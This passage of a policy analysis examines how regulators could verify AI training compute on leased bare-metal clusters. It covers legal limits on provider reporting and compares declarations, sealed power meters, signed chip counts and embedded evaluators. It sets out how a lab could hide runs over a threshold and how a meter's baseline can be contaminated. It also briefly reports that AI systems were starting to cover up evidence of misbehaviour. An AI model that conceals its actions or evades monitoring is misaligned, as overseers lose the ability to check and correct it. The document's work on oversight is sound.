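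The closest precedents are cases about child sexual abuse images. US law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court relied on this difference when it held that Google had not acted as a government agent by scanning files. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents either, because it also required them to report what they knew but did not require them to monitor customers.

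The safest law is therefore rather weak for bare metal, because the provider knows so little about its customers' jobs. Requiring providers to inspect those jobs would gather more information but would look much more like a government search.

Lu also argues that customers can reasonably expect privacy when they encrypt their data or use confidential computing. She compares encryption to locking a container, which can protect the contents from a search without a warrant. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment had not traditionally protected. Lu thinks later Supreme Court decisions about mobile phones and location records favour stronger protection, but courts have not settled the question for cloud data.

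The main reply to the privacy objection is that a regulator can learn much without reading anything private. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no Fourth Amendment protection for the numbers they dialled, because they gave those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing purchased and used the same way. A bare-metal provider could therefore probably report the customer's name, the number of GPUs and the dates of the lease without violating the Fourth Amendment.

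Detailed power readings would be a harder case. They come from the provider's own meter and don't contain the customer's data, but a regulator might want them because they could reveal whether the customer was training a model. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that using a thermal imager to learn what was happening inside a home was a search. The government would have good arguments that *Kyllo* doesn't apply here, because a data centre has much less protection than a home and the provider already has the readings. Its case would be weaker if it made the provider install new sensors only to classify a tenant's work.

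Customer consent could remove the problem, but courts disagree about how much a person gives up by accepting terms of service. A customer that had clearly agreed to regulatory monitoring would have a weak complaint. OpenAI's bare-metal agreement with CoreWeave restricts what CoreWeave may access and measure, so a provider would struggle to treat a contract like that as consent to a broad search.

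Providers could bring their own challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts often allow rules that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. Lu thinks a requirement to report how much computing a customer used and when would probably meet that standard. A requirement to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks might not, because the provider would have to give an opinion it may have no sound basis for.

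Lu considers an order to build a way around encryption the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, and she argues that forcing a provider to write such code would make it contradict its own promises about privacy. Others have argued that purely functional code should not have this protection. The FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone raised the issue, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the court resolved it.

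A bare-metal provider has no software on the server, so an order to inspect the customer's work could require it to install some or create another means of access before it could deal with the encryption. That would strengthen the provider's argument that the order was too burdensome.

Lu would address this by limiting mandatory reports to objective measurements and transaction records. She accepts that this makes oversight less useful, because the figures that are easiest to collect may be poor indicators of how dangerous a model is.

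## Could oversight be restored without handing the provider the scheduler?

A bare-metal customer could keep its scheduler and still accept much closer checks on its training runs. It could declare large runs in advance, and the provider could compare the declaration with its own records. An independent body could seal meters onto the power supply or the network. The chips could sign reports of their own activity. Outside evaluators could read the job records inside the laboratory. They are the most likely to find out which model the machines are training, but it is unclear whether they can see those records.

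### A run that outgrows its declaration

Suppose a laboratory leases 25,000 H100s as bare metal for 180 days. It declares one training run of 8 × 10^25 operations, below a legal threshold of 10^26, and says that the cluster will serve users afterwards. It expects to reach 40% of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

25,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second

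At that speed the declared run takes about 94 days. If the laboratory keeps training the same model, it passes 10^26 on day 117, so anyone who notices the overrun at once has about three weeks to act.

The laboratory could also hide the excess in the declaration itself. If the chips really reach 50% of their peak, the model's training passes 10^26 operations on day 94, just as the run is due to end. Or the laboratory could stop on time, declare another run for a "new" model, and start it from the old model's last checkpoint. Each run would be below the threshold, but together they could train one model with more than 10^26 operations.

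| Measure | Training continues after day 94 | Chips run faster than declared | A "new" model continues the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and provider's records | Noticed within days, if the provider checks traffic as well as invoices | Missed | Missed |
| Sealed power meter | Probably noticed within a day | Missed | Missed |
| Signed operation counts | Probably noticed within days | Noticed on day 75 | Total visible, but not the link between the runs |
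| Evaluators with job records | Noticed at their next check | Noticed if the records include utilisation | Probably noticed |

### Declarations checked against the provider's records

Before the run, the laboratory would state how many chips it will use, in which number format, at what share of peak speed and for how long. It would also state what the cluster will do after the run. The provider would check the customer and the chips against its inventory, then compare its measurements with the declared timetable. The laboratory would report the final total, and the provider would tell the regulator about any mismatch.

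Invoices alone would be useless in the example. The lease continues after day 94 whatever the cluster is doing, and the theoretical ceiling passes 10^26 on day 47 even if the laboratory is honest. The provider would have to look at its fabric counters. During the run, all 3,125 servers exchange updates, and that traffic should stop when the cluster switches to serving users. A provider that checked once a week would know by about day 101 whether it had stopped.

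The provider couldn't detect an understated speed, because none of its records count operations. A regulator could reduce this problem by assuming 50% of peak speed unless the laboratory justified a lower figure. The 94-day run would then count as 10^26 operations from the start. A second declared run is harder to deal with, because the provider would see the training it expected.

A declaration identifies the customer and gives a figure for the computing, but the regulator has to trust the laboratory for most of that figure and trust the provider to check it. The declaration can't stop anything by itself, but it gives the regulator a specific statement to enforce, and the three weeks between day 94 and day 117 might be long enough to obtain an order against the lease.

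No US rule now requires such a declaration, and the EU's notification duty does not involve the compute provider in checking the developer's figure. Laboratories would probably object to revealing the size and timing of their next model. They also have honest reasons to extend a run, such as a model that is still improving, so they would need a quick way to amend a declaration before exceeding it.

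### Meters sealed against both sides

A provider that owns shares in the laboratory or depends on its fees may prefer not to notice an overrun. An independent body could instead install meters that neither company can open, as electricity companies seal the meters they bill from. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping a power meter onto an input cable, which would work in existing data centres. The independent body would have to confirm that no other cable feeds the servers, place the meter between the servers and any batteries, and control the key that signs the readings.

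In the example, the verifier would have 94 days of readings from openly declared training, so it would know this run's power cycle well. If the cycle continued on day 95, the verifier would probably notice within a day, judging by the simulations described earlier. The meter wouldn't reveal an understated speed, because power readings don't convert reliably into operations. Its readings also wouldn't show whether the training was for a new model or a continuation of the old one.

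The verifier could make its detector more sensitive by recording the permitted inference work beforehand, but the laboratory might contaminate those recordings with training. Kimpson tested this by adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set his detector's alarm level. The detector then missed one type of hidden training completely, although it still flagged more than 99% of openly run training. An inspector who tested it only with openly run training would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson therefore recommends testing detectors with training that resembles the permitted work as closely as hidden training would.

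A sealed network meter would measure which servers exchange data and how much, so it could show that all 3,125 servers were still working together after day 94. It would be harder to install because H100 servers commonly have a separate fabric connection for each GPU, which could mean 25,000 links. Metering a sample of them might be enough to detect the overrun.

Neither kind of meter can stop a run. An alarm would also be a poor reason to cut the power automatically, because the detector built by Kimpson and colleagues responds to any load with the right rhythm, whether or not it is training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

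The equipment is still experimental. Kimpson used a single GPU from Amodo Design, which hosts machines fitted with sensors for security research. No AI data centre appears to have sealed meters for checking training. Laboratories would probably object that detailed readings reveal how fast they train and how often their runs fail. A meter that reported only whether training was happening would reveal less, but everyone would have to trust the software that classified the readings.

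### Signed reports from chips and network cards

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running or what it has measured. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and at start-up the chip records a fingerprint of its firmware. A verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprint with its key and returns them. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents the customer from reusing an old statement.

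H100s can already produce such reports for confidential computing. The reports help show that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but they don't include the number of operations the chip has done. Including that number would require a counter that the customer can't reset, and no commercial GPU appears to offer a signed count.

A signature would expose invented readings, but a wrong count can also carry a valid signature, so the counter itself needs the hardware protection that Rahman and Tajdari assume. The provider could still help by giving the verifier the serial numbers of all 25,000 chips, so that the laboratory couldn't leave some out unnoticed.

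Signed counts would reveal the understated speed. At 50% of peak, the total would reach 8 × 10^25 on day 75, 19 days before the run passed 10^26. The simple overrun is a little harder to detect because inference also adds to the count. But inference generally uses much less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does, so the count should rise more slowly after day 94 if training has stopped. If it didn't, the verifier would have good reason to ask why.

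A count can't show that the "new" model is the old one. Kimpson and colleagues mention chips that log their activity for later analysis, and such a log could include fingerprints of the weights. A verifier could then look for a run that started with the weights another run ended with. The laboratory could defeat a simple comparison by changing the weights slightly before restarting, so this method would need much more development than a counter.

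A provider-run DPU could supply signed reports sooner, because the provider can already lock the customer out of the card and run monitoring software on it. The reports would cover only traffic that passes through the card. Many clusters use separate, simpler network cards for the fabric, so the DPU would measure user requests and perhaps storage traffic, but not the exchange of training updates. In the example, a lack of user requests after day 94 would be suspicious. The regulator would have to trust the provider's software on the card, and the laboratory would want proof that it wasn't copying the laboratory's data.

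The DPU can also cut a server off from any network that runs through it, but it can't single out one model. A chip could in principle stop after a set number of operations. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposal by Petrie for licences enforced by a chip's firmware, which he intended for export controls. If each chip in the example were licensed for 3.2 × 10^21 operations, its share of the declared run, training would end at the declared total whatever the laboratory and the provider wanted. Inference on those chips would stop too, until the laboratory obtained new licences. Customers would have reason to fear a mechanism that could disable 25,000 GPUs by mistake or on a foreign government's instructions.

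### Evaluators who can read the job records

The laboratory's scheduler can already record most of what a regulator would want. A law could require the laboratory to keep those records and show them to outside evaluators but not to the provider. The evaluators would match the declared run to an account in the scheduler, add up its jobs and restarts, and check which checkpoint each job loaded. They would report to the regulator if the total passed 8 × 10^25.

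In the example, they would find the overrun at their next check after day 94, or earlier if someone had already extended the job's time limit. They would see from each job's utilisation figures that the speed had been understated. They would also have the best chance of connecting the two runs, because the job's script would normally name the checkpoint and they could ask the engineers about it. They might miss a run that the laboratory had moved to another provider or disguised as several smaller ones.

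Evaluators can't stop a run from outside the scheduler, but the laboratory can stop it at a set limit. An administrator could cap the run's account at about 3.4 billion GPU-minutes, the time the declared run needs at 40% of peak speed, and set Slurm to kill the job when it reaches the cap. The evaluators would check that nobody had raised the cap and that the 40% figure was right. The records they check also need protection from the laboratory's own AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in October 2026 that monitoring tools should count as security-critical because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

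### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" so that it could verify safety commitments, report incidents and assess training processes. He cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

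In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic gave compute information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and said it was giving evaluators "deep access" instead. METR can therefore presumably see some compute information, but the announcement does not explicitly promise scheduler records.

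Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This access might not be enough to check a declared run, because Slurm can restrict which of other people's jobs an ordinary user sees. The evaluators would then need an administrator's right to read all jobs.

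METR isn't allowed to see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Without the architecture, it may not know how many parameters a model has, and then it couldn't estimate training compute by the common rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). It would have to use chips, hours and utilisation instead, which come from the scheduler and the GPU measurements.

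METR has since assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Similar terms might work for a declared run, because METR could report that the run had exceeded its limit without giving the number of chips. The public would have to trust METR's finding. METR also lists reviews of Anthropic's risk report and a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents that autumn, but no audit of a training run's compute.

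OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The company's description of their access, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, but doesn't mention compute or scheduler records. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can sample checkpoints from it. If that were the run in the example, dated checkpoints could show that it had continued too long, but METR would have no comparable view of other runs.

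The same post criticises the agreements as short pilots with limited access to staff and none to Slack, the workplace chat service. It also says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator would have to do that kind of checking for a declared compute limit. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a run had passed its limit, Apollo might need the job records to say so publicly.

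The labs worry most about trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports fears that evaluators could take information to competitors. Measures under discussion included having lab staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. According to the article's sources, as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. NDTV reports that Anthropic can now require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

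The evaluators' independence is also in question because the laboratories choose them. Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first named evaluator, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The laboratories also grant access voluntarily. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed in November that legislation include embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. If lawmakers set such a limit as a number of computing operations, the evaluators would need compute records to check compliance.

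### Matching the job list to the machines

Evaluators who read the scheduler's records still depend on the laboratory to keep them honestly. The provider could help check the records without seeing any jobs. A lease of 25,000 GPUs supplies 600,000 GPU-hours a day, which should equal the hours in the job list plus the hours when machines were idle or broken. If the list accounted for only 400,000 GPU-hours and power readings showed that nearly every server was busy, the evaluators could ask what had used the other 200,000.

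This comparison would expose missing jobs and work that bypassed the scheduler, but not jobs listed under false names. The evaluators would need inventories and power readings from every provider the laboratory used. Some contracts would have to change first, since OpenAI's bare-metal agreement with CoreWeave restricts what CoreWeave may do with its measurements. But the comparison needs no new chips or sealed meters, and a laboratory that already lets evaluators read its job list would reveal little more by letting them count its machines.
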